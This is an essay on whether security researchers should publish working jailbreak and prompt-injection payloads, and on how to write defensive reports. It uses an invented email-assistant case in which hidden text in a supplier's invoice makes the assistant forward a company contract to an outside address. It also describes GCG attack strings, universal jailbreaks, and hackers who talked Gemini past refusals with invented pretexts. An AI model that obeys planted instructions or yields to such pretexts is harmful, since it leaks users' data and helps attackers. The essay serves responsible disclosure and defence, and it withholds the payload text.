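# Publishing Working Jailbreak and Prompt-Injection Payloads: Who Gains, and How to Write a Defensive Report

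## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the ways a flaw is made public

Researchers who get past an AI system's safeguards usually write up what they found, and they must decide whether to include the exact text that worked. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the system from giving harmful help or taking unauthorised actions. For example, vendors train models to refuse certain requests, screen messages with classifiers, and check permissions before a model can use a tool. The text that gets past these safeguards is the payload, and a reader can copy and use it without understanding the rest of the report. If the report already names the product and describes the test conditions, the damage and a proposed fix, the researcher is choosing between two versions that differ only in whether they include the payload.

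Most of the systems discussed here are large language models (LLMs) and the applications that companies build on them. An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece.

### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and the attacker is the user. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classes jailbreaks as attacks by the system's main user, who only needs to be able to send it messages. The harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation, either the vendor whose model has produced something embarrassing or the victim of whatever the user does with the answer. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his weblog, Simon Willison (2025) rated embarrassing screenshots as the most common risk, and he wrote in March 2024 that he had heard of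 no real crime that a jailbreak had made possible. He wrote that two and a half years ago, and models can do much more now.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Willison, who coined the term in 2022, chose it because the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere and gives the model the result as a single prompt. He holds that there is no prompt injection unless text is joined in this way. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of indirect prompt injection, the remote form of the attack, in which the attacker doesn't interact with the application directly but leaves text where the application is likely to retrieve it. NIST points out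 that the person harmed is often the application's own user, who may only have asked for a summary.

The weakness lies in how LLMs work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep data separate from commands. An LLM has no such separation and predicts what comes next in a single stream of text. Training it to favour some parts of that text over others makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. David C therefore prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged outsider can get to use its privileges on their behalf.

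The definitions of "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not settled. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy classed jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The 2025 edition classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" and reserves "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user adds instructions to more trusted ones, such as the developer's. The attacks overlap because many applications keep part of their safety rules in the developer's prompt, where an injection can override them. The difference still matters to anyone buying protection. Willison warns that a filter trained on jailbreaks may let through an injected request to find and forward a document, because the request contains nothing harmful on its face.

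### Why the same words can work on several models

Some jailbreaks transfer, meaning that a text written against one model also works on another, even one with a different design or different training data. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites results from early chatbots. Prompts that an automated system generated against two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude-1 and GPT-4 and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. All of these models are long out of date, so the rates should not be assumed to hold for current ones.

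Jailbreaks seem to transfer between models partly because the models are similar internally. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open-weight models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it worked strongly on the first model and when the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. Transfer is still inconsistent, particularly to models with heavy safety training.

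Publishing a payload found in one vendor's product may therefore affect several vendors, including some that don't know the payload exists. Injections probably transfer less well than jailbreaks in one respect, because an instruction to send an email does nothing in an application that cannot send email.

### One case at five levels of detail

In an invented example, a company gives its staff an email assistant that can search a mailbox, open attachments and send messages. An employee asks it to summarize the morning's invoices. One of them, from a supplier, contains an instruction that a person looking at the page would not see: [withheld text]. The assistant follows it, finds a contract in the mailbox and forwards it to an address outside the company. The employee gets the summary and notices nothing. A researcher has found this flaw in a test account and now wants to publish it.

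The case is plausible. One of NIST's examples of indirect prompt injection is a model in an email client that forwards mail to an attacker's inbox. The assistant also combines the three properties that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

The researcher can describe the attack at five levels of detail.

| Level of detail | What the report on the email assistant would contain |
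| --- | --- |
| Exact payload | [withheld text], word for word as it stood in the invoice |
| Fill-in template | [withheld text], with blanks for the document to take and the address to send it to |
| Technique | An attacker hides an instruction in a business document that the assistant will open during routine work |
| Class of weakness | Indirect prompt injection: the model does not reliably separate text to read from instructions to carry out |
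| Boundary crossed | The content of a supplier's document may not cause the assistant to send company files outside the company |

The rows run from most to least specific, but a less specific row may be more dangerous. Copied word for word, the invoice payload would fetch a particular contract and send it to the researcher's own test address. An attacker would have to work out which words to change, whereas the template has that work already done.

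A technique is a general method that can produce many payloads, but turning it into a working payload can take some effort because exact wording matters. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (summarised in Willison 2026), Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models classify the source of a text largely by its style. When they changed the style of attack texts but kept the meaning, the average success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. Someone who knows only the technique may therefore write several versions that fail before finding one that works. However, David C points out that an attack can be rephrased in endless ways, so the published payload is unlikely to be the only one that works.

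A class of weakness is a root cause that many techniques share. Software security has a public catalogue of these causes, the Common Weakness Enumeration. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the catalogue as a universal language for them. The paper found that machine learning researchers had several competing schemes for classifying harms but had not agreed on one.

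A boundary is a rule about which source, person or component may cause which action or see which data. 0din's *Prompt Injection*, an entry in the scope of a bug-bounty programme for AI models, appears under the heading "Security boundary". David C passes on a simple rule that a model should hold only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. For example, a supplier has no right to send the company's contracts anywhere, so an assistant should not have that right while it reads the supplier's invoice, whatever the invoice contains.

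A report can include any of the five levels without the others. A screenshot of a payload posted without comment leaves readers to guess which rule the system broke. The sentence in the table about the boundary is exact without quoting any of the payload.

### Terms for flaws and for publishing them

Most of the vocabulary comes from software security. A vulnerability arises from a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, according to the definition that Cattell and colleagues take from the main public register of vulnerabilities. An exploit is the code, file or text that takes advantage of a vulnerability, so a jailbreak or injection payload is an exploit. A proof of concept is a working demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw. It need not do any damage, and its text can be withheld. In the email case, the researcher could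 forward a dummy contract to their own address and publish a recording of the result without the payload.

The invoice attack fits the definition of a vulnerability, since the company would lose a confidential document. Many jailbreaks fit it poorly, because a model that gives forbidden advice may not have leaked or broken anything. Cattell and colleagues propose the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. They note that models routinely make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to its vendor, but a report of a repeatable way around the filter is useful. They also note that vendors often run their models as online services without a publicly visible version number, so outsiders can't reproduce a flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

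The remaining terms describe who learns of a flaw, and when. Full disclosure means publishing all details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure means the researcher first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or on an agreed date. The embargo is the period between the two, when everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) gives the example of Google's Project Zero, which allows vendors 90 days to produce a fix and then waits another 30 before publishing. Non-disclosure means the researcher never tells the public about the flaw, but may tell the vendor.

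Only full disclosure requires publishing the payload, because by definition it leaves nothing out. After an embargo, the researcher still has to choose how much detail to publish, and practice varies. Happe and Cito tabulated what 16 papers on LLM-driven hacking had released. Ten published their code and prompts in full, three printed example prompts without the code, two offered material on request and one released nothing. Richard Fang and colleagues, whose agents attacked websites, judged that the downsides of a public release outweighed the benefits. Andy Zhang and colleagues, who built a set of hacking tests called CyBench, released their work so that others could check the results and build on them. Happe and Cito lean towards openness, but their argument concerns general-purpose tools; for specific vulnerabilities they recommend telling the vendor first. Their count is better evidence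 of how researchers treat tools than of how they treat single payloads.

### Who reads the report

Once a report is public, the researcher cannot control who reads it. Six kinds of reader matter here, and they can use its contents in very different ways.

The vendor, which makes the model or product, can do the most to fix the cause of a flaw. It can retrain the model, adjust a classifier, change how the application handles documents and search its logs for earlier uses of the same attack. A vendor that runs its own service also sees traffic from all its customers. Willison quotes with approval a statement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, describing systems that identify and block attack campaigns as the company learns of them.

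The deployer runs the product in its own service or organisation. In the invented case, this is the company whose staff use the assistant, and it probably cannot retrain the model. It can require a person to approve mail before it leaves the company, keep the assistant away from contracts, or switch it off until a fix arrives. Users have fewer options. They can keep an agent logged out of their accounts and give it narrow tasks, as Stuckey advises for OpenAI's browser, rather than telling it to go through their email and do whatever seems necessary. Willison thinks it is unfair to ask users to make such security decisions at all.

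Other researchers can check the finding, try it on other systems and test whether a proposed defence holds.

Regulators and other officials can order changes to a product or restrict it, and may act on a single report. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer. According to Anthropic's statement, which Willison reproduces, the order contained no specifics, and the company believed the cause was a jailbreak of Fable 5 that someone had reported to the government. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities found with it were minor. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report at Anthropic's request and without pay, concluded that the model had been doing ordinary defensive work, repairing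 faulty code. That conclusion clearly suited Anthropic. Even so, the episode is a reason to write reports for officials as well as engineers, and to state what a jailbreak let someone do that they could not have done without it.

An attacker can copy the payload, fill in the template or start from the technique. How useful each one is depends on the target. The text from the invoice, for example, is useless against a company whose assistant cannot send mail. If the researcher warned nobody before publishing, the attacker reads the report on the same day as the company that stands to lose the contract.

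## Capability and understanding: what a reader gains from a report

An attacker can act on a report sooner than a security engineer can. Suppose the report on the email assistant includes the hidden text from the invoice. The attacker can replace the researcher's address with their own, name a document to steal, and send the invoice the same day. The engineer has to reproduce the attack, find out why it worked, develop a fix, check that staff can still send ordinary email, and roll the fix out, which could take weeks.

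### Capability transfer and defensive understanding

Capability transfer is what a report enables readers to do that they could not have done, or not as soon, without it. It depends on what each reader could already do. An attacker who has already written a working payload for the same attack gains nothing from the published one. If a skilled attacker could write a payload in two days from a redacted report, which omits the payload, publishing it saves that attacker two days. An unskilled attacker who could never have written one gains the ability to carry out the attack.

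Defensive understanding is knowledge of why an attack worked that lets a defender predict and stop other attacks of the same kind. Someone who installs a filter that blocks only the published text stops one attack but can't predict the next. An engineer who knows that the assistant keeps its permission to send mail while it reads suppliers' documents can predict that the attack would also work from a delivery note or a contract, and can remove the permission in all of those cases at once.

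A report can give readers the capability to attack a system before defenders have turned their understanding of the attack into protection. This happens when the time from reading the report to the first successful attack is shorter than the time from reading it to a working defence in the systems at risk.

Printing the payload usually saves time for both the attacker, who doesn't have to write it, and the engineer, who doesn't have to reconstruct it. It probably saves the attacker a larger share of the total work, because writing the payload may be most of the attacker's job, while reproducing the attack is only the start of the engineer's. If the vendor has had months of warning and its fix is already running when the report appears, the payload is useless against that product, although it may still work on another vendor's.

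### Where payload, technique and boundary fit among information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads, and four of those forms apply to reports on AI flaws.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. A payload is a data hazard because its danger lies in the exact characters. The fill-in version of the invoice text is also a data hazard.

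An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A technique is such an idea, although the results of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell suggest that using one can take considerable preparation. Bostrom adds that merely showing something to be possible can encourage others to try it. A recording of the email assistant forwarding a dummy contract shows that the attack is possible, even with the payload blanked out.

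Pointing to a particularly potent idea creates an attention hazard, even if the idea is already public. An adversary must search among many ways to do harm, so a pointer to an effective one saves effort. This is the main risk in describing a boundary. Someone who reads that a supplier's document can make the assistant send files outside the company knows which product to attack and through which channel, but still has to find wording that works.

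In Bostrom's template hazard, a "template" is a model that people imitate, not a text with blanks. His examples are a bad role model and a firm whose organisation a competitor copies. The closest equivalent in a security report is a full record of what the researcher tried, how they judged a near miss and what they changed next. Such a record could give a beginner a method to follow even if the researcher removed every payload.

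Leaving out the payload therefore removes the data hazard but leaves some of the others, and it can slightly increase the attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because secrets attract people. He cites *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A black bar across a screenshot may attract some readers for the same reason. Even so, an attacker who reads the redacted report still has to work out the payload, which the full report would have supplied.

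Bostrom set out only to catalogue harms. A researcher deciding what to print also has to estimate how common those harms are and weigh them against the benefits of the information.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out what determines whether publishing research that helps people fake news articles or voices would, on balance, increase misuse or reduce it. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. They left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, and presented the answer as one input to a decision about publishing.

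They begin with what attackers would have had without the publication, which they call counterfactual possession. The more likely an attacker is to discover the same thing independently or get it from another attacker, the less a publication adds. They advise considering all wrongdoers, because it is easy to focus on the most capable, who need no help, and conclude that publishing is harmless.

The cost of finding a jailbreak without help varies greatly between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models under identical conditions. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A payload for Grok 4.5 may therefore save a competent attacker only a few hundred dollars, while one for Fable 5 could be worth far more. An attacker less skilled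 than FAR.AI's testers would save more in either case.

Attackers might also get the information anyway if another researcher publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility, along with the related argument that a paper adds little to what is already in print. They suggest asking instead what decision one would want the whole field to make. This is persuasive for a payload that a rival might publish next month, since two rivals who each expect the other to publish will both publish. It seems too strict for a payload that has been on a public forum for a year. Although reprinting that payload still draws attention to it, people who already have it gain no new capability.

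The next factor is how well each side can absorb and apply what it reads. Some publications contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless without money, equipment or further knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of readers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone's size depends on what the researcher publishes, and ready-made exploit code extends it to people with hardly any expertise. They call this the "script kiddie" case, after a slang term for people who run others' attacks without understanding them.

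Using a payload may take no more than copying and pasting, so printing it mainly helps the least skilled attackers. A description of the technique is more useful to moderately skilled attackers, who can turn it into a payload but would not have thought of it themselves. The most skilled attackers gain least from either. Describing the technique but withholding the payload is therefore a weak defence against state intelligence services, though it works better against unskilled attackers.

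Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing without code or practical tools also makes the knowledge harder for less capable defenders to apply. A small company with no security staff might be able to paste a payload into a test mailbox but not to design its own test. If the assistant obeys the payload, the company has learned of an urgent problem, but if it doesn't, the company knows only that this particular wording failed and may feel safer than it should.

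Knowledge of a defense can also help attackers, who can design around a detector once they know how it works. In tests of Grover, a generator of fake news articles, the articles left after filtering out those its detector caught were harder to detect. So a report that explains how a vendor's classifier failed gives attackers some help even if it contains no payload.

Defenders also need a fix that works and that they can spread. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental or can be removed with a superficial change, whether a solution can be imposed centrally, and how readily people will adopt it. They think publication often favours defence in ordinary software because a patch is usually quick to write, fully resolves the flaw and can be installed automatically over the internet. They contrast this with a case in which criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief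 executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks and prompt injections, which attack software that a vendor often runs on its own servers. The vendor can block a published payload for every customer at once, about as easily as a website's owner can change its code. But the block doesn't fix the underlying flaw. A payload may stop working within days of publication, while attackers can still use the same technique to write new ones. If the vendor can block a payload quickly, most of the harm from printing it happens in a short period, and so does much of its usefulness for testing a live system.

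### What counts as understanding

The writer of almost any jailbreak report can claim that it teaches defenders something, so a stricter standard is useful. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, proposes one for academic research. It asks researchers to decide whether they have found a new vulnerability that helps people understand how LLM security fails or merely a better attack on an old one. The post criticizes researchers for competing over slightly higher success rates. In the typical paper it describes, a known method X becomes X' and works 5% more often on models already known to be vulnerable.

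By this standard, a paper is not worth writing for another fictional scenario that gets a model to break its rules, another way of encoding a forbidden request, or a small change that gets an old attack past a patch. Researchers already know that such patches leave the cause in place. A systematic way past a defence that its makers claim is robust would qualify, as would an attack on a new kind of system. The author accepts the objection that incremental work can train people who later make larger discoveries, but would still prefer them to work on more promising problems.

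The standard is harder to apply to a payload that works for reasons nobody knows. The best-known examples come from GCG, a method that adds a string of text to the end of a request and repeatedly adjusts the string, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The resulting strings can look like gibberish. The post includes GCG among the valuable discoveries and says its strings "surprisingly transfer across models". The surprise suggests that researchers did not understand the transfer well enough to predict it. Angell, Brinkmann and He's work on model similarity has since partly explained it.

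GCG passes the post's test because it was new, even though no one could fully explain it. The test is therefore a good way to judge whether a finding deserves other researchers' time, but a weaker way to judge whether it gives defenders understanding. A more direct way to test understanding is to have an engineer predict which of ten unfamiliar inputs will get past the safeguards, or which of ten differently configured products will fail, before and after reading the report without the payload. If the predictions improve, the report has conveyed some understanding.

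The discovery of GCG gave readers some understanding by this test. An engineer who learned that a program could find jailbreak strings, and that they carried over between models, could predict without seeing any particular string that a defence tested only against jailbreaks written by people would probably fail. A single string posted without the method or the transfer results would have given a working attack to everyone who copied it, but engineers could have predicted almost nothing from it.

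A researcher may also understand one part of a system and not another. Suppose the hidden text in the invoice is program-generated gibberish, and no one knows why the model obeys it. The researcher can still explain that the contract left the company because the assistant had permission to send mail to any address while reading a document from outside. An engineer can predict that any other text the model obeys will have the same result, and can prevent that result without learning why the model obeys.

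A chatbot jailbreak is harder to explain in this way if refusal training was the only safeguard, because there may be no missing permission check or approval step to account for the harm. The researcher can still report which model versions were affected, how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, and whether small changes to the payload made it fail. A payload that fails when one character changes calls for a different defence from one that survives paraphrasing. These measurements allow modest predictions, but the researcher should not present them as an explanation. Printing the payload would let readers study it, and they might eventually find an explanation, but anyone could use it in the meantime.

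### Scoring a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates how serious a jailbreak is. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the Fable 5 episode had shown that the industry had no consistent way to judge jailbreaks. The scale covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking, so it doesn't cover the attack on the email assistant. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The rating is based on scores on four axes.

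Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit collections and other AI models. The top score is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and whose misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower, because an attacker who must sort good answers from bad needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace. A jailbreak that scores zero on this axis is rated CJS-0, whatever its other properties.

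Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same jailbreak works. A jailbreak that helps with a single vulnerability scores zero. Universal jailbreaks are at the other extreme. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defines them as jailbreaks where the same added text draws out forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated subjects. Such a payload gives readers more capability than its author may have tested, because they can attach it to their own requests.

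Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak technique into a working attack, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that works on the first or second attempt scores high, and one that needs expert prompting and many retries scores low.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

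Publication directly affects this last axis, discoverability. If a researcher finds a difficult jailbreak and tells only the vendor, its discoverability score stays at zero, but publishing the technique would raise it to the maximum. Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional severity level, so publication alone can raise that level. Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

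The draft scores techniques but doesn't score payloads separately, and that is the distinction a researcher most needs when deciding what to print. A report that fully describes a technique but withholds the payload would apparently get the same discoverability score as one that prints both. The difference might appear under ease of weaponization, since a reader with the finished text can skip the skilled prompting. But Anthropic scores that axis assuming the attacker already has the "recipe", and it is unclear whether that means the general method or the exact words. A later version could settle this by scoring a report twice, once with the payload and once without.

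Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show that a jailbreak's severity depends on the tools available at the time. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, so the capability gain is large. If someone gets a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain and the severity level are both zero, because every scanner detects it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two further examples from the draft. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection exercise of the kind common in tutorials is CJS-0.

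This moving baseline keeps people from treating every embarrassing output as an emergency, but it can also hide the combined effect of many publications. Once a payload for one model is public, attackers can use that model without its safeguards, so it arguably becomes one of their existing tools. The next researcher to unlock the same ability in another model could then report a smaller capability gain. If each researcher publishes because the last one did, every decision looks minor on the scale, yet attackers end up with working payloads for all the models. Scoring a single jailbreak doesn't guard against this, but asking Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what decision one would want from the whole field does.

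The scale is a draft by Anthropic, which has an interest in how officials judge jailbreaks of its models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in a newsletter for security professionals, argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem. It also objects that the scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters much more in an agent with access to a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

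The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, has since released a similar framework for use across vendors. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores four closely related properties from zero to three and also uses a baseline that moves as models improve. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. The release gives the idea wider support among vendors but doesn't answer the objection about who runs the framework.

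### A worked example with invented figures

A small calculation can combine the considerations so far, using only invented figures, to show which figures determine the answer.

Suppose 5,000 companies use the email assistant, and 100 attackers already know how to write the malicious invoice. Each attacker targets one randomly chosen company every ten days and succeeds unless that company has protected itself. The vendor's fix will protect everyone 30 days after the report appears. If the researcher withholds the payload, no company protects itself before then, and the attackers carry out 100 × 30 ÷ 10 = 300 thefts.

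Now suppose the researcher prints the payload. It immediately equips 40 new attackers, who make 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120 extra attempts before the fix. It also lets 500 companies, a tenth of the total, test their systems and put a defence in place by day ten, protecting them for the remaining 20 days. In those 20 days the 140 attackers make 280 attempts, and a tenth of them fail. Early protection prevents 28 thefts and the new attackers add 120 attempts, so printing the payload causes 92 more thefts.

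In general, with one attempt per attacker every ten days:

Change in thefts = (new attackers × days until the fix − all attackers × days of early protection × share of companies protected) ÷ 10

The table changes one input at a time.

| Invented case | New attackers | Companies protected early | Extra attempts | Thefts prevented | Change in thefts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 40 | 500 | 120 | 28 | +92 |
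| Few attackers needed the text | 5 | 500 | 15 | 21 | −6 |
| Many companies use the text | 40 | 2,500 | 120 | 140 | −20 |

With the other figures unchanged, printing the payload reduces thefts if it equips at most seven new attackers and increases them if it equips more. If it equips 40, printing reduces thefts only if at least 2,143 companies protect themselves early. That is more than two-fifths of the companies using the product, and each would have to read the report, test its assistant and act within ten days.

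A quicker fix can make printing the payload do more harm than good. In the case where 2,500 companies use the text, suppose the vendor's fix arrives on day 20. The new attackers make 80 extra attempts, but the companies now get only ten days of early protection, which prevents 70 thefts. Printing the payload therefore causes ten more thefts, whereas with the slower fix it prevented 20. If the fix is coming soon, deployers have little time to benefit from testing, while the new attackers start at once. Waiting until the fix is in place would avoid this harm for the product concerned.

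The calculation is crude. It treats all thefts as equally bad, assumes that attackers never improve on the text, and ignores research that the payload might make possible later. It also favours printing by assuming that no company can use the redacted report to protect itself. A good redacted report would name the boundary and the missing control, and many companies could respond by requiring a person to approve outgoing mail. In the case of the 30-day fix, if half of the 2,500 companies could do this by day ten without seeing the payload, withholding it would lead to 250 thefts and printing it to 280.

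## Does the exact text help attackers?

In the invented email assistant example, printing the payload did more harm than good once it equipped eight or more new attackers. Nobody seems to have measured how many new attackers a real report equips. The available evidence covers related questions, such as whether attackers copy published prompts, what they can find without those prompts, and how fast vendors respond.

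### Cox's argument and Miessler's reply

In November 2025 Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, published *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*. A red team attacks a client's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. OPSEC, short for operational security, means keeping useful information away from an opponent. Cox objected to red teams that post libraries of their attack prompts on the open internet. Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quoted her at length and disagreed. As he presents it, her case rests on four premises:

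1. A published prompt works for anyone who copies it.
2. Many attackers would not otherwise have it.
3. An attacker can turn one prompt into many others.
4. Attackers copy faster than defenders can fix.

Cox only implies the second premise, when she remarks that a "celebrity" red teamer did all of the attacker's work. She states the fourth more strongly than the list does, arguing that these attacks cannot be patched at all because hardening a system against even 50,000 prompts leaves nearly infinite variations. The point about speed comes from Miessler's attempt to restate her argument in its best form.

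Miessler answers the first premise by distinguishing prompts that red teams use for testing, which they may publish, from prompts that worked against an actual customer. He and his friends in the business keep the second kind back and share at most the technique or category. This is a fair answer to Cox's charge that a red team with a public library endangers every client it has ever had. But it also concedes that the exact text gives attackers at least some help, since he would otherwise have no reason to hold those prompts back.

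On the second premise, he says that anyone who wants to launch these attacks at scale has long known how to build a program that combines and reworks attack text. He calls the third "potentially true" but thinks attackers can generate variants without starting from a published prompt, and that better AI models keep making this easier. On the fourth, he accepts that no defence stops every attack but argues that one stopping 50–90% of them would still reduce risk significantly. He gives no measurements to support those figures.

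Miessler also compares the dispute with an older one over Metasploit, a public toolkit of working software exploits, and says Cox must show why prompts are different. He offers thin evidence for his general claim that sharing attack methods helps defenders more than attackers. It comes from his own AI system, which used more than 64 agents to argue the two positions, and he describes the results as mixed but leaning towards defenders.

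Most of his reply defends telling people how attacks work, which a report can do by explaining the technique without printing the payload. His own practice on printing payloads that work on a particular product is close to what Cox wants. They do disagree about general libraries of prompts, and about how much a ready-made prompt helps someone who doesn't have one.

### Whether attackers copy published prompts

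Xinyue Shen and colleagues, in *Do Anything Now* (2024), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online, where anyone could copy it, for more than 240 days. Those models are now obsolete, so the study shows how slowly vendors once reacted, but not what a posted prompt does now.

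*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) provides better evidence about serious attackers. It examined how government-backed hackers had used Google's Gemini chatbot. In a handful of cases, the hackers pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts and changed only the final instruction, for example to request malware. When one group tried this with coding tasks, Gemini carried out a simple format conversion but refused the follow-up request. The same group then pasted in a different public prompt and asked for a program to flood a website with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group abandoned the session.

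These hackers belonged to state-backed groups and could presumably have written something better, but they tried the easiest option first, as Cox's first premise predicts. The prompts didn't work. Google had an interest in reporting that its safeguards held, and it could count only the attempts it noticed, so it may have missed jailbreaks that succeeded. Still, vendors have had time to block a prompt that has become well known, which fits the pattern of a short harmful period after publication.

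Google's later reports describe more improvisation than copying. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), a hacker linked to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini declined, but helped after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. The hacker then reused that excuse for phishing and for exploiting other software. An Iranian group posed as students writing papers. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described another group that told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a research project to support the role. Google doesn't attribute any of these pretexts to a published jailbreak, and a person could think of them unaided.

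The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports no "direct attacks" on frontier models during 2025 by the state-backed or propaganda groups it tracks. That is hard to reconcile with the competition pretext unless Google's definition of a direct attack excludes ordinary misuse, including talking a model out of a refusal. Readers would be wrong to conclude that state hackers had not jailbroken any models.

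For prompt injection, the most relevant evidence is Google's search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known kinds of injection, published in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives the scale as two to three billion pages a month. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most of the injections came from individual website owners running experiments or pranks, and did not use the advanced methods in recent research. Some pages contained commands to delete all files on a user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

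Shamelessly Plugged's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes a Google post in which researchers reported no significant amount of advanced attacks, such as the use of data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Google's researchers inferred that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. So working payloads had been public for up to a year or more without spreading across the public web.

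Google's finding supports Miessler in that it is good evidence against mass copying onto websites, but it is weak evidence about targeted attacks. Google searched only static public pages, excluding social media, so it could not have found the attack on the email assistant, where the malicious invoice arrives in a private mailbox. An attacker who wants a particular company's contract has no reason to post the payload where a web archive will collect it.

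Other researchers found more worrying activity but did not trace it to publications either. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that attackers were using injections on web pages, and counted 22 techniques for building the payloads. The attackers' aims included getting past AI systems that review advertisements, promoting a phishing site and making unauthorised transactions. Forcepoint, another security company, found live payloads partly by searching for stock phrases. That method picks up the crudest attacks, which have been common knowledge for years, and can't show who copied what from whom.

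None of these findings links a successful attack to a payload that a researcher had published. That might be because few attackers copy such payloads, or because copying is hard to detect. An exact search misses a copy if the attacker has replaced the researcher's address with their own, and attackers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. A vendor could detect more copying by searching its logs for close variants of one payload in the months before and after publication, and counting the new accounts that used them. This would directly estimate the number of new attackers, the most important figure in the calculation.

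### What attackers can find for themselves

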